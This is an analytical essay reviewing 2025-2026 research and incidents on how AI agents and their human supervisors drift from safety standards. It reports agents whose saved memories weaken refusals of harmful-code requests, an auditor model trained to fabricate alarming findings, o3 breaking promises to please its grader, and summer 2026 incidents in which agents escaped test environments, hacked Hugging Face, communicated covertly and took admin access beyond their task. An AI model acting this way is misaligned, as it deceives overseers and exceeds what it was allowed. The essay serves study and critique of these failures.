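*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop using a safeguard after doing well without it. The agents solved maths and science problems. Before each problem, they chose between writing Python code, which deducted 0.7 points from their score, and reasoning unaided, which deducted 0.2. A right answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Easy problems were those the main model could reliably solve unaided, so skipping the code was the better choice on them. On a hard problem, writing code was the better choice if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points, because it deducted an extra 0.5 points and a right answer earned 5.

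Each agent solved between zero and five easy problems and then a hard one from a set of 157. Along the way it read a summary of its earlier choices and rewards, and its instructions required it to draw at least one lesson from them. The main model was Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a small model with about 4 billion weights. Han and colleagues also trained two versions of it to use the tool more. They trained one with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and the other with GRPO, which here rewarded right answers and tool use.

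| Easy problems solved first | Tool use, original model | Accuracy, original model | Tool use, GRPO version | Accuracy, GRPO version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2% | 54.8% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| 1 | 52.9% | 52.9% | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| 2 | 38.2% | 52.2% | 32.5% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 32.5% | 47.8% | 26.8% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 52.2% | 22.3% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 24.8% | 50.3% | 17.2% | 45.2% |

All figures are for hard problems. The DPO version's tool use also fell by about half, from 59.2% to 28.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini showed a smaller drop, from 58.6% to 47.1%.

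The agents seem to have made the same mistake as managers who trim a safety margin because nobody has needed it lately. But the drop in accuracy is less clear than the drop in tool use. The GRPO version got 52.2% of the hard problems right after both one and four easy problems, although its tool use nearly halved in between. After five easy problems, the original model solved only seven fewer of the 157 hard problems than after none. Many of the hard problems apparently didn't need the tool.

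The researchers also did not include agents that had solved the same easy problems *with* the tool, so some of the decline could come from the longer context rather than from the lesson that the tool was unnecessary. The instructions may also have misled the agents. The example printed in the paper offers 1.2 points for a right answer but is followed by a hard olympiad question. If the agents saw that figure whenever they faced a hard problem, the tool would have had to raise their chance of success by 42 percentage points before using it improved their expected score.

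Han and colleagues describe the result as a loss of alignment, meaning that the agents moved away from their trained behavior. However, the test concerns a burdensome safeguard rather than values. The agents were told to maximize their reward, and at worst they became less effective at doing so. The models are also very small by the standards of late 2026.

### Notes from ordinary work

In the tool-use test, the agents kept their whole conversation as well as the summaries, so the test resembles one long run. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested saved notes more directly in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. Their coding agent, built on the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on a standard collection of software bugs for three rounds and condensed its attempts into general strategies. They then gave it requests for harmful code, with those strategies in its context.

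Without the strategies, the agent had refused 99.4% of the harmful requests. With them, it refused 54.4%. The share of requests that succeeded in getting harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. (The remaining quarter were neither refusals nor successes.)

That is a very large change, but it probably isn't normalization. The notes came from fixing bugs, so they presumably contained no earlier instance of the agent helping with something harmful that it could build on. Perhaps several paragraphs of advice on how to finish coding tasks made a request for malware look like another coding task. Any text of that length might also have had some effect. A control with notes on an unrelated subject could have tested this.

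Shao and colleagues tested agents whose memories did contain a lesson. They wrote 40 short histories of an agent working in sales, customer service, medicine or finance, including the feedback it had received, and followed each with a new request. One medical agent, which had received good feedback for offering reassurance and breathing exercises, gave the same advice to a user who had been shot. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, but none did so without the memories.

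The comparison with and without memories shows that the histories caused the behaviour. But the researchers wrote those histories to mislead, so the figure measures how readily a model follows a misleading record, not how often an agent would acquire one in real use.

The researchers gave the agents a short instruction to treat their memories as reference only and decide independently, which helped somewhat. The average rate of harmful choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its starting level.

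### One refund

To see how such a record might build up on its own, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it connected refunds with good ratings.

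They contrast this with a model that wrote its own coding problems and trained on them. Over 200 training steps, its share of safe answers to harmful requests fell with no such break. They conclude that training reduces safety gradually, while a single incident can trigger a change through memory.

There is good reason to expect this, because one saved memory can affect every later request that resembles it, while one step of training usually changes the weights only slightly. The evidence for the contrast is thin, though. The collapse at round 60 comes from a single simulation with ten test requests, so each request counts for ten percentage points. A smooth curve can also hide sudden changes. If a model's answers to 100 harmful requests each flip from refusal to compliance at different training steps, the refusal rate will decline gradually even though each answer changed suddenly.

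Of the cases in the memory experiments, the refund comes closest to meeting the four-part test. The agent made an exception, the exception worked, and it became the policy for later customers. The case falls short because there is no sign that the agent recognized the refund as an exception when it granted it.

### Suggestions stored as decisions

A memory can also mislead an agent even if it doesn't record a past success, when the software that writes the memory doesn't record where the information came from. Suppose a user tells an agent that they live in Seattle, and in another conversation a third party says the same about the user, who never confirms it. The agent may save "The user lives in Seattle" in both cases, although only the user's own statement justifies changing their address. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse.

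The researchers built 350 pairs of conversations that differed only in who had made a claim. In one version the user stated it, while in the other it came from another source, such as an outside document or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopted it. They ran these conversations through seven methods of writing memories, each with seven recent models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some unauthorized claims ended up as facts about the user, decisions by the user or standing rules. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it saved none of the unauthorized claims.

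On average, 17.8% of the unauthorized claims gained authority in this way. The agents saved only 26.0% of the unauthorized claims in any form, so about two thirds of those they saved (17.8/26.0) gained authority. When Zhan and colleagues required the software to keep the claim, 55.8% gained authority. When they also required it to record who had made the claim and whether the user had endorsed it, the figure dropped to 9.9%.

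Agents that received a wrong note with its source stripped out took the unauthorized action 50.3% of the time on average. In a test of the full process, from conversation to saved note to later action, the rate was 16.9%. It fell to zero when the software labeled each note with what it could authorize. Success on legitimate tasks hardly changed (39.7% without labels and 40.0% with them), so the labels did not work by making the agent refuse everything.

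The same loss of context could turn an exception into a rule. If a user lets a coding agent skip the tests once because the test server is down, and the agent saves only the note "skip the tests", it would skip them in every later run without noticing that it was departing from the standard. This would resemble a waiver kept on file without the reasons for it. Zhan and colleagues did not test permissions that expire, but their results make this failure plausible.

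Agents could catch such errors by questioning their own notes, but most don't seem to. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test that plants harmful content in agents' memories, finds that agents rarely check stored information as carefully as new information from outside. Claude Opus 4.6 was a clear exception, so language models don't inevitably trust their memories this much.

### Notes that agents ignore

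Other experiments suggest that agents make surprisingly little use of much of what they save. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tampered with agents' memories to see whether the agents' behaviour changed. The paper distinguishes raw experience (step-by-step records of earlier runs) from condensed experience (short lessons drawn from those runs).

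Agents relied heavily on the raw records. Their performance dropped on most tasks when the researchers removed the records or swapped in records of unrelated tasks. The condensed lessons mattered much less. Performance usually stayed about the same when the researchers garbled the lessons, replaced them with irrelevant advice or filled the space with meaningless symbols. In one system that saved only lessons, removing them made the agent worse, but replacing them with symbols barely did. The agent apparently benefited from having any block of text there. The researchers found similar patterns in larger and newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

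This complicates the result with the coding agent, whose refusals collapsed after it read its own condensed strategies. If meaningless symbols can help an agent as much as real lessons do, a long block of notes might have weakened the coding agent's refusals regardless of their content. Nobody seems to have tested this. Zhao and colleagues measured task success, not safety, so their findings may not apply to refusals.

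These findings are easier to reconcile with the results on authority. Many of the condensed lessons were vague, and for some tasks the models already knew enough to do without them. A note about where a user lives is specific, and the agent in that experiment could not do the later task without it. So a vague note such as "be efficient" may have little effect on an agent, while a specific one such as "skip the tests" could have a large effect. A full record of a run in which the agent skipped the tests is probably even riskier, because agents follow raw records most closely.

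### Following the group

Han and colleagues also tested whether agents copy each other. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B played three rounds of an investment game in which each decided whether to put its money into a shared pool. If enough of them invested, everyone's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the investors lost 20% and the others kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw what the others had done.

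The researchers call investing "collusion", and they trained some versions of the model to avoid it. When success required four investors, 76.8% of the untrained agents invested at the start, compared with 57.1% of those trained with DPO and 35.7% of those trained with GRPO. Investment rose in later rounds, even among the trained agents. In one game with GRPO-trained agents, five invested in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Agents that had not invested at first mentioned the previous round's result when they started investing.

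The number of investors required mattered more than anything else. With a threshold of two or four, investment rose from round to round. With six or eight it fell, often almost to zero. A simple calculation shows why. If each of the other seven agents invests with a probability of one half, an agent that invests will succeed with the following probabilities:

| Investors required | Chance that investing succeeds |
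|---|---|
| 2 | 99% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 23% |
| 8 | 1% |

The agents' first attempt usually works when the threshold is low, and they see that it worked, but when the threshold is high it usually fails and they stop. The size of the reward mattered less than the threshold. With a threshold of six, only the largest reward the researchers tried led the untrained agents to invest more over time.

The word "collusion" makes the agents' behavior sound worse than it was. Their instructions described a shared public pool and told each agent to maximize its final capital. They never used the word "collusion" or forbade investing. Investing harmed nobody, and everyone got richer when a group invested together. The experiment shows that seeing others succeed can override a preference learned in training, but not that agents will copy each other in breaking a rule they have been given.

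Training worked better in a negotiation game. Agents argued over a number, such as a city's noise limit, with some assigned to push it up and the rest to push it down. Han and colleagues counted a violation whenever an agent failed to push in its assigned direction. Over six rounds, violations increased among untrained Qwen3-4B agents and GPT-4.1-mini agents but stayed low among agents trained with DPO to stick to their role. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's general conclusion that such training offers little protection. Training may protect an agent well when it closely resembles the situation the agent faces, as it did here.

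In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, agents cheated, and they called it normal practice more often after a message from a cheating colleague. Agents may therefore take a justification from a colleague's message as well as an example. The investment game ran for only three rounds with the same eight agents, so it can't show whether newcomers would have kept investing.

### Simulated drift

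In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated 847 workflows in which teams of AI agents handled business tasks. Drift cut the simulated agents' success rate from 87.3% to 50.6%, a drop of about 37 percentage points, or 42% of the starting rate. The 42% figure is widely repeated, but Rath did not measure it on working agents. The paper does not set out the rules that made the simulated agents change, so readers can't tell how much of the drop follows from the assumptions.

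It is easy to miss that the paper reports a simulation. The abstract and results describe one, but the limitations section refers to data from financial services and to observation windows of up to 18 months, as though someone had observed real systems.

The comparison is also partly circular. Rath classifies a system as drifting if it scores badly on a stability index that includes how often humans have to step in and how often the agents agree with each other. Rath then reports that drifting systems need more human intervention and have more conflicts between agents, which the definition nearly guarantees.

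Another problem with the index is that it compares an agent's behaviour with its first 20 interactions, so an agent that found a better way to do its job would also lose points for stability. A drop in the index would be a reason to examine what had changed. Rath's proposed remedies, such as showing agents examples of their early behaviour, are reasonable ideas to test on real agents. The claim that combining them would reduce drift by 81.5% also comes from the simulation.

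### Training toward the grader

Unlike memory and imitation, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. The model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. If a shortcut scores well, the model will take it more often. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely try to score well in ways their developers did not intend, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program or downplaying problems.

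In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. At first they rewarded it for findings that looked concerning, or for correctly identifying a behaviour they had planted. It learned to manufacture alarming findings and to state conclusions it had not established. They got much better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and by using models with nothing to find in half of the training cases.

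The auditor had learned a particular trick, but a model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. This is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Any systematic difference in the copies' behaviour then shows whose wishes the model follows. The researchers didn't put this information in the instructions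 because a capable model might have recognized it as a test.

They applied this method to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and had to break the promise to complete the task. The late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Learning that the grader rewards completing the task rather than honesty thus multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late one.

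The same trend appeared across 14 coding tests in which the documents described trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three alternatives instead, the model's choices changed little during training. This makes it unlikely that the later versions were simply more responsive to anything the documents said.

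These were intermediate versions of the model, and safety training might have changed the result. The promise test compares only two of these versions, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding. The results are still the clearest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can gradually move a model away from what its developers want. This drift happened before deployment, so it differs greatly from the drift of an agent during a run.

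### Habits that nobody rewarded

A grader can make a habit more common without rewarding it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(score, trait) / average score.

The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to score higher, for whatever reason.

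Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts skip a safety check. The grader never looks at the check, but attempts that skip it have more time for the rest of the task, so they score 0.6 on average while the others score 0.5. Suppose also that training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its score. After one round, the share that skip the check is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 23%.

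After ten rounds it is about 61%, and after twenty about 91%. Real training adjusts the weights in a more complicated way, but the logic is similar. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports an experiment with a very simple model with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Traits became more common when they accompanied high-scoring actions and rarer when they accompanied low-scoring ones, although the reward did not depend on the traits.

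Much of the debate about which traits training favours has relied on verbal arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for making these arguments quantitative. It divides the change in how common a trait is into the parts caused by each training pressure. The aim is to help developers find and remove the pressure that makes a bad trait spread.

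One verbal argument is that varied training favors reward-seeking, or working out what the grader rewards, over tricks that work on only one kind of task. If a model trains on 50 kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick earns points in about 2% of the training, while reward-seeking can earn points in all of it. *Physics of RL* finds that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge in a mathematical toy model. If real models behave like the toy one, developers can't prevent reward-seeking just by adding more kinds of task.

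Without an outside grader, the direction of change can be almost arbitrary. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a model with 2 billion weights choose its own scores during training. All 60 runs started from the same model, but the resulting versions behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one became a party loyalist, and another began announcing that its answers deserved full marks. Zhong presents this as a toy project, and results from such a small model are weak evidence about large ones.

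### Selection and acceptance

Reward changes behaviour by selection. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of an AI that tends to grab nearby trash. If grabbing it leads to high reward, training strengthens whatever produced the grabbing, even if neither the AI nor anyone else has considered whether grabbing trash is acceptable.

Normalization of deviance, by contrast, requires people to knowingly accept a departure from a standard, as NASA's engineers did with the O-rings, and then judge the next departure against it. In the example with the skipped safety check, nobody notices a departure, and the grader scores the last attempt by the same standard as the first. The share of attempts that skip the check rises from 20% to 91%, but this increase meets none of the last three conditions of the four-part test.

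The two processes also preserve different habits. A group can go on accepting a practice that benefits nobody, like the inflated estimates in the dark-room experiments. Selection tends to remove a habit that lowers the score, unless the habit comes with something that raises it. To undo a selected habit, developers have to change what earns a high score, as Rosu and Wang did with their auditor. Clearing the record of earlier decisions might break a chain of precedents, but it wouldn't remove a selected habit.

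The agents in the investment game fall in between. Rewards changed their behaviour, but only because the agents read about the rewards and took them into account. Their weights stayed the same, and an agent with an empty record would have started again with the preference it learned in training.

Selection and acceptance can also occur together. Suppose developers discover that their grader rewards skipping a check, decide the problem is too small to delay a release, and judge the next model by whether it skips the check more often than the current one. Training selected the habit, but the developers accepted it and made it their new standard. All four conditions then hold for the company, even if only the first holds for the model.

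## Observations of deployed agents and the people who supervise them

Once a company releases an agent, users decide how closely to watch it. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default for permission before each action. Users could answer each request or turn on automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from late 2025 and early 2026 to see how these choices vary with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

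Anthropic prefers to explain the rise in automatic approval as a change in how users supervise, though it could also mean that they grow careless after a run of good results. A beginner who checks every action in advance rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which fits this explanation.

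The comparison has some weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Some of the shift toward automatic approval may only show people discovering a setting. The data cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February was averaging about five a day. People that enthusiastic may have trusted the agent from the start, in which case the curve could rise without any individual becoming more trusting.

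Interruptions are also a poor measure of vigilance. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real coding sessions, users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. Bad code can be fixed if users object after the agent has written it, but they have to object beforehand to stop it from deleting a database.

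### What people catch

In August, Anthropic announced that software would take over most approvals. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of poor scrutiny, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. A security newsletter, *the human in the loop illusion*, cites an earlier figure of 93%. The increase could mean either that users scrutinize requests less or that the agents have improved.

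In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and at some point in each session one permission request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. New software called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding human review would have helped little, since testers caught only six commands that the software missed, which would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

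The testers had no projects at stake, and people may take more care with their own files. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which would exaggerate the decline. The company was also announcing a product that did well in the test. But even if real users were three times as attentive as the testers, they would approve 59% of dangerous commands.

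The same users reject 39% of the *plans* that Claude Code submits for approval. They seem to pay attention to the direction of the work and very little to individual commands. On this evidence, Anthropic's February explanation is right about the quality of the work, and the worry about carelessness is justified for rare, dangerous actions. Both documents also support the same commercial conclusion, that people should approve fewer actions by hand, which is a reason to want outside replications, especially of the experiment.

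A tester who approves a dangerous command without reading it hasn't noticed any departure, so standing permissions come closer to normalization. A user who clicks "don't ask again" turns one approval into a saved rule for later ones, which meets the fourth condition of the four-part test. By June 2026, 62% of users had done this for shell commands (direct instructions to the computer) or used a mode that skips all permission checks.

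### Careful reviewers who wave actions through

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found little sign that the people who approve actions without looking are the careless ones. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could easily be chance.

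Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Their odds of doing so were still about 2.8 times as high after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more.

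Perhaps other people's accidents reassure developers whose own work has gone well, as near misses reassured people in the experiments. It is also possible that people who approve carelessly run into more trouble and so know more about it. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these. Nor can it rule out that some respondents tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire asks, which would link any two answers. (The researchers did discard most of their 583 submissions, largely to remove careless or fraudulent ones.)

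A supervisor can also describe a change in their own standards, which a survey can't show. The programmer Simon Willison used to distinguish sharply between professional work and "vibe coding", in which someone uses an agent's code without looking at it. In May 2026 he reported that he no longer reviewed every line the agents wrote, even for software that other people depend on (Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*). He felt guilty about it and named normalization of deviance as part of what was happening. Each time a model writes good code without his checking it, he becomes more likely to trust it later when he shouldn't.

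Willison's account meets the four-part test better than any of the statistics. He had a standard, noticed that he was departing from it, went ahead, and now considers it normal not to review code for routine work. The best defence of this practice is also his, that in a large company he wouldn't read every line of another team's software either, and would investigate only if something went wrong. His reservation is that Claude Code, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose.

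An organization may not see this happening. Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, imagines a company whose staff edit customer announcements drafted by AI. After a run of drafts without major problems, the staff shorten their checklists and edit more lightly. Nobody had recorded the checklists or given anyone time for them, so from a distance the system seems to run smoothly until a false promise reaches a customer. The company then blames the editor. This hypothetical case shows how structural secrecy could hide drift in supervision as well as damage to a machine.

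### The absence of attacks

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, made a similar argument about companies in a December 2025 essay. His main concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Language models don't reliably ignore such instructions, yet companies increasingly let the models' output trigger consequential actions. Most of the time nothing bad happens, and the companies relax human oversight because "it worked last time". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes Rehberger's conclusion that these companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

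A record without serious failures is even weaker evidence of safety for an agent than it was for the shuttle. Each shuttle flight at least tested the O-rings against hot gas. A month without a successful attack doesn't test an agent's defences if nobody attacked it, and an attacker may be waiting until the agent controls something worth stealing.

Willison responded by asking whether anyone would care before prompt injection caused real economic harm that made headlines. He has since predicted an AI equivalent of the Challenger disaster, according to Lenny's Newsletter.

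Rehberger's claim about drift concerns people. He also says that models will not consistently follow instructions, but that would be true even if their failure rate never changed.

The essay doesn't measure how many companies behave this way, and some do test their defences. For auto mode, Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to try 72 attack scenarios, ten times each, and none succeeded against its three newest models. This is much better evidence than a month in which nobody noticed a problem. But if the ten attempts at each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test amounts to about 72 independent trials, and the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 4%. That bound covers only attacks like the ones the firm tried. In a separate exercise with different attacks, the software that reviews actions still missed 7% of them after improvements.

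### Comparing AI companies with NASA and Boeing

Rehberger's argument relies on one mechanism, false reassurance from past success. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies show four mechanisms that preceded three disasters: Challenger, the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

| Mechanism | Example from a past disaster | Claimed parallel at AI companies |
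|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's slipping launch schedule | Competition between companies, and between the US and China |
| False assurance from prior success | Flights that returned with damaged O-rings | Models that pass their tests and cause no visible harm |
| Structural secrecy | Workarounds at Three Mile Island that operators didn't report | Safety researchers' concerns that may not reach those who decide on releases |
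| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees who did certification work on the regulator's behalf | Companies that write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

Unlike the shuttle cases, the Boeing case involved a system whose power grew. Boeing began with minor flight software meant for rare situations, then gave it more power over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. Companies that give an agent more permissions in stages could repeat this pattern even if they never loosen their tests.

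The parallel on oversight is less convincing as a case of drift. The US aviation regulator lost some of the independence it once had from Boeing. AI companies have faced little outside oversight from the start, as Barkett and colleagues partly concede when they call it "embryonic". Lacking oversight from the start may be as dangerous as losing it, but it doesn't show that anyone's standards slipped.

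Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the larger weakness. Safety researchers have left and companies have revised their safety policies, which fits normalization but also fits companies learning under difficult conditions, and "consistency is not proof". They grant that AI companies are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, but doubt that awareness is enough.

They would distinguish the two explanations by what the revisions follow. If companies are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new information about safety. If companies are normalizing deviance, the changes should follow competitors' moves, and the policies should become more permissive over time. The main policies go back only to 2023 and 2024, but successive versions are public, so researchers could classify each change and compare its date with a timeline of releases and incidents.

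The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an anonymous and critical account of these policies, describes a clause that lets a company lower its safety standards if a rival releases first, which is the kind of change the test would look for. As written, the clause is plainly a response to competition. But it doesn't lower the company's standards unless the company uses it, and a single clause isn't enough to show a trend.

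The test would also need a baseline, because competitors release models so often. Suppose significant rival models appear at random, once every three weeks on average. Then about 76% of dates would fall within 30 days after a release, and so would most revisions, even if the companies ignored one another. Researchers would have to show that the share of revisions in that window is higher than 76%, and that those revisions are looser than the rest.

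Some changes will have both kinds of cause. When Anthropic stopped asking users to approve each action, it had new safety information from the experiment with the 1,053 testers. It also reported that business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. I would count the change mainly as learning, because Anthropic replaced a weak check with one that did better in tests. An outsider would be more confident of that if the company had also published cases in which safety data led it to make a product slower.

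### A simulated small firm

Evidence about drift in the agents themselves is thinner. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) is about how small firms deploy agents, but reports a simulation with a fictional Hong Kong asset management firm and 415 invented contact records. An agent had to email quarterly updates only to current clients who counted as professional investors and had consented to marketing. A manager then complained up to six times that the agent was reaching too few people, but never permitted it to contact anyone else.

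When the agent's instructions stated the three limits, it emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs after six complaints and in 2 of 15 after three. The abstract gives only the 2 of 15 figure. When the instructions said only that the agent helped with client communications, it emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs. In one of these runs it emailed 220 people, only 14 of whom were eligible. About 60% of the 220 had no demonstrable consent. The abstract's figure of 94% seems to be the share who were ineligible for any reason.

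The 13 bad runs are better evidence about the firm than about drift in the agent. The firm's legal obligations included the standard, but nobody had given it to the agent, so the agent had no stated limit to depart from. The four runs with clear instructions are closer to drift, and in those runs the pressure was toward the goal the manager kept emphasizing, a bigger number.

The agent seems to have protected the consent rule more than the investor-status rule, until keeping it would have left the pool small. In one version of the data, ignoring consent would have expanded the pool from 14 people to 140, and ignoring investor status would have expanded it to 94. The agent ignored investor status and kept to the consent rule. It gave up consent in a version where ignoring investor status yielded only 19 people. These results do not fully fit Voroshilov's argument that the agent sacrificed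 whichever rule was easiest to drop, regardless of its legal weight.

A supervisor who read the emails would have noticed nothing wrong, because each was accurate and well written. The violation was in who received them. Voroshilov sells advice on AI governance and tested a product he designed in the same paper, but this point about supervision doesn't depend on how well the product works.

### The incidents of summer 2026

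In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked another company. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes hundreds of agents that gained internet access and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Reports followed that some OpenAI agents had used an old website to communicate with each other despite restrictions, and that some had attacked a software repository. According to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026), Google announced in September that Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May without knowing it.

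In its August announcement, Anthropic described three incidents of its own, in which auto mode stopped an action by Claude inside the company. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public site. In another session, it tried to shut down so many processes that it would have destroyed other teams' work. When asked to arrange read-only access to billing records, it chose a role with full administrative control.

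All three actions served the assigned task, but each went, in a single step, far beyond what the task allowed. They look like the actions of an agent that pursued its goal directly and gave too little weight to limits. The attack on Hugging Face looks similar, since the agents wanted information that would help them score well. It also fits the finding that reinforcement learning can teach a model to side with its grader. Gradual acceptance would instead leave a record of an agent crossing a small limit, noting that nothing had happened, and using that to justify crossing a larger one.

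Such a process is more plausible in the OpenAI case than in the others. Millar reports that the agents coordinated over several months, and agents that read each other's messages could pick up precedents from them. But the coordination would look much the same if each agent had been trying to get the information from the start.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the incidents were mainly a failure of security and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. They would put additional money into control (restricting and monitoring what agents can do) before alignment (giving agents the right goals). Their position falls between those of many AI safety researchers, who regard the incidents as a crisis of alignment, and many security professionals, who blame companies that neglected basic precautions.

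They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. OpenAI's standards drifted only if it once kept stricter controls and relaxed them, or noticed earlier breaches and let them pass, and weak precautions alone don't establish either. If someone saw the agents' messages on the old website, judged them harmless and allowed the tests to continue, the case would resemble that of the O-rings. If nobody saw the messages, nobody could have accepted them, and OpenAI had a monitoring failure instead.

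Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that the agents' behaviour came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. I'm less reassured, because agents that hid their behaviour well would not be in the reports.

### What incident reports leave out

Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, as evidence that safeguards are falling behind. The count rose by 55%, but a count doesn't show how often AI use leads to an incident. If the use of AI doubled over the same period, recorded incidents per use fell by 22%. Actual incidents could also have risen much faster than the count if most went unreported.

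Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, neither figure is the risk in an ordinary session. The comparison between the two modes is also uncertain, because people chose their own mode and may have used different modes for different work.

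Many incidents probably go unreported because nobody notices them. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions. If an agent used by one of the other 80% read a file of passwords and then wrote good code, the developer might never find out. Companies also decide what to disclose and when, and Google's announcement came about four months after the events.

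The agent's reasons are the hardest part to recover. Investigators can read what an agent wrote before it acted, but a model's stated explanation doesn't always reflect what produced the action. They could learn more by taking the log of a run that ended in a serious breach, deleting the smaller, earlier breaches, and having the same model continue many times from just before the serious one in a sealed copy of the environment. If the model no longer committed such a serious breach, the earlier ones had helped cause it; otherwise, the goal alone was probably enough.

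## Which mechanisms carry over to AI agents

"Drift" in human organizations covers at least ten mechanisms, and an AI agent can share some of them without the rest. The comparison therefore has to be made one mechanism at a time. Replaying an agent's log with its earlier breaches removed, for example, would test one cause of drift separately.

In the table, "shown" means researchers changed the supposed cause and agents' behaviour changed with it. "Plausible" means agents have what the mechanism requires, but nobody seems to have tested the link.

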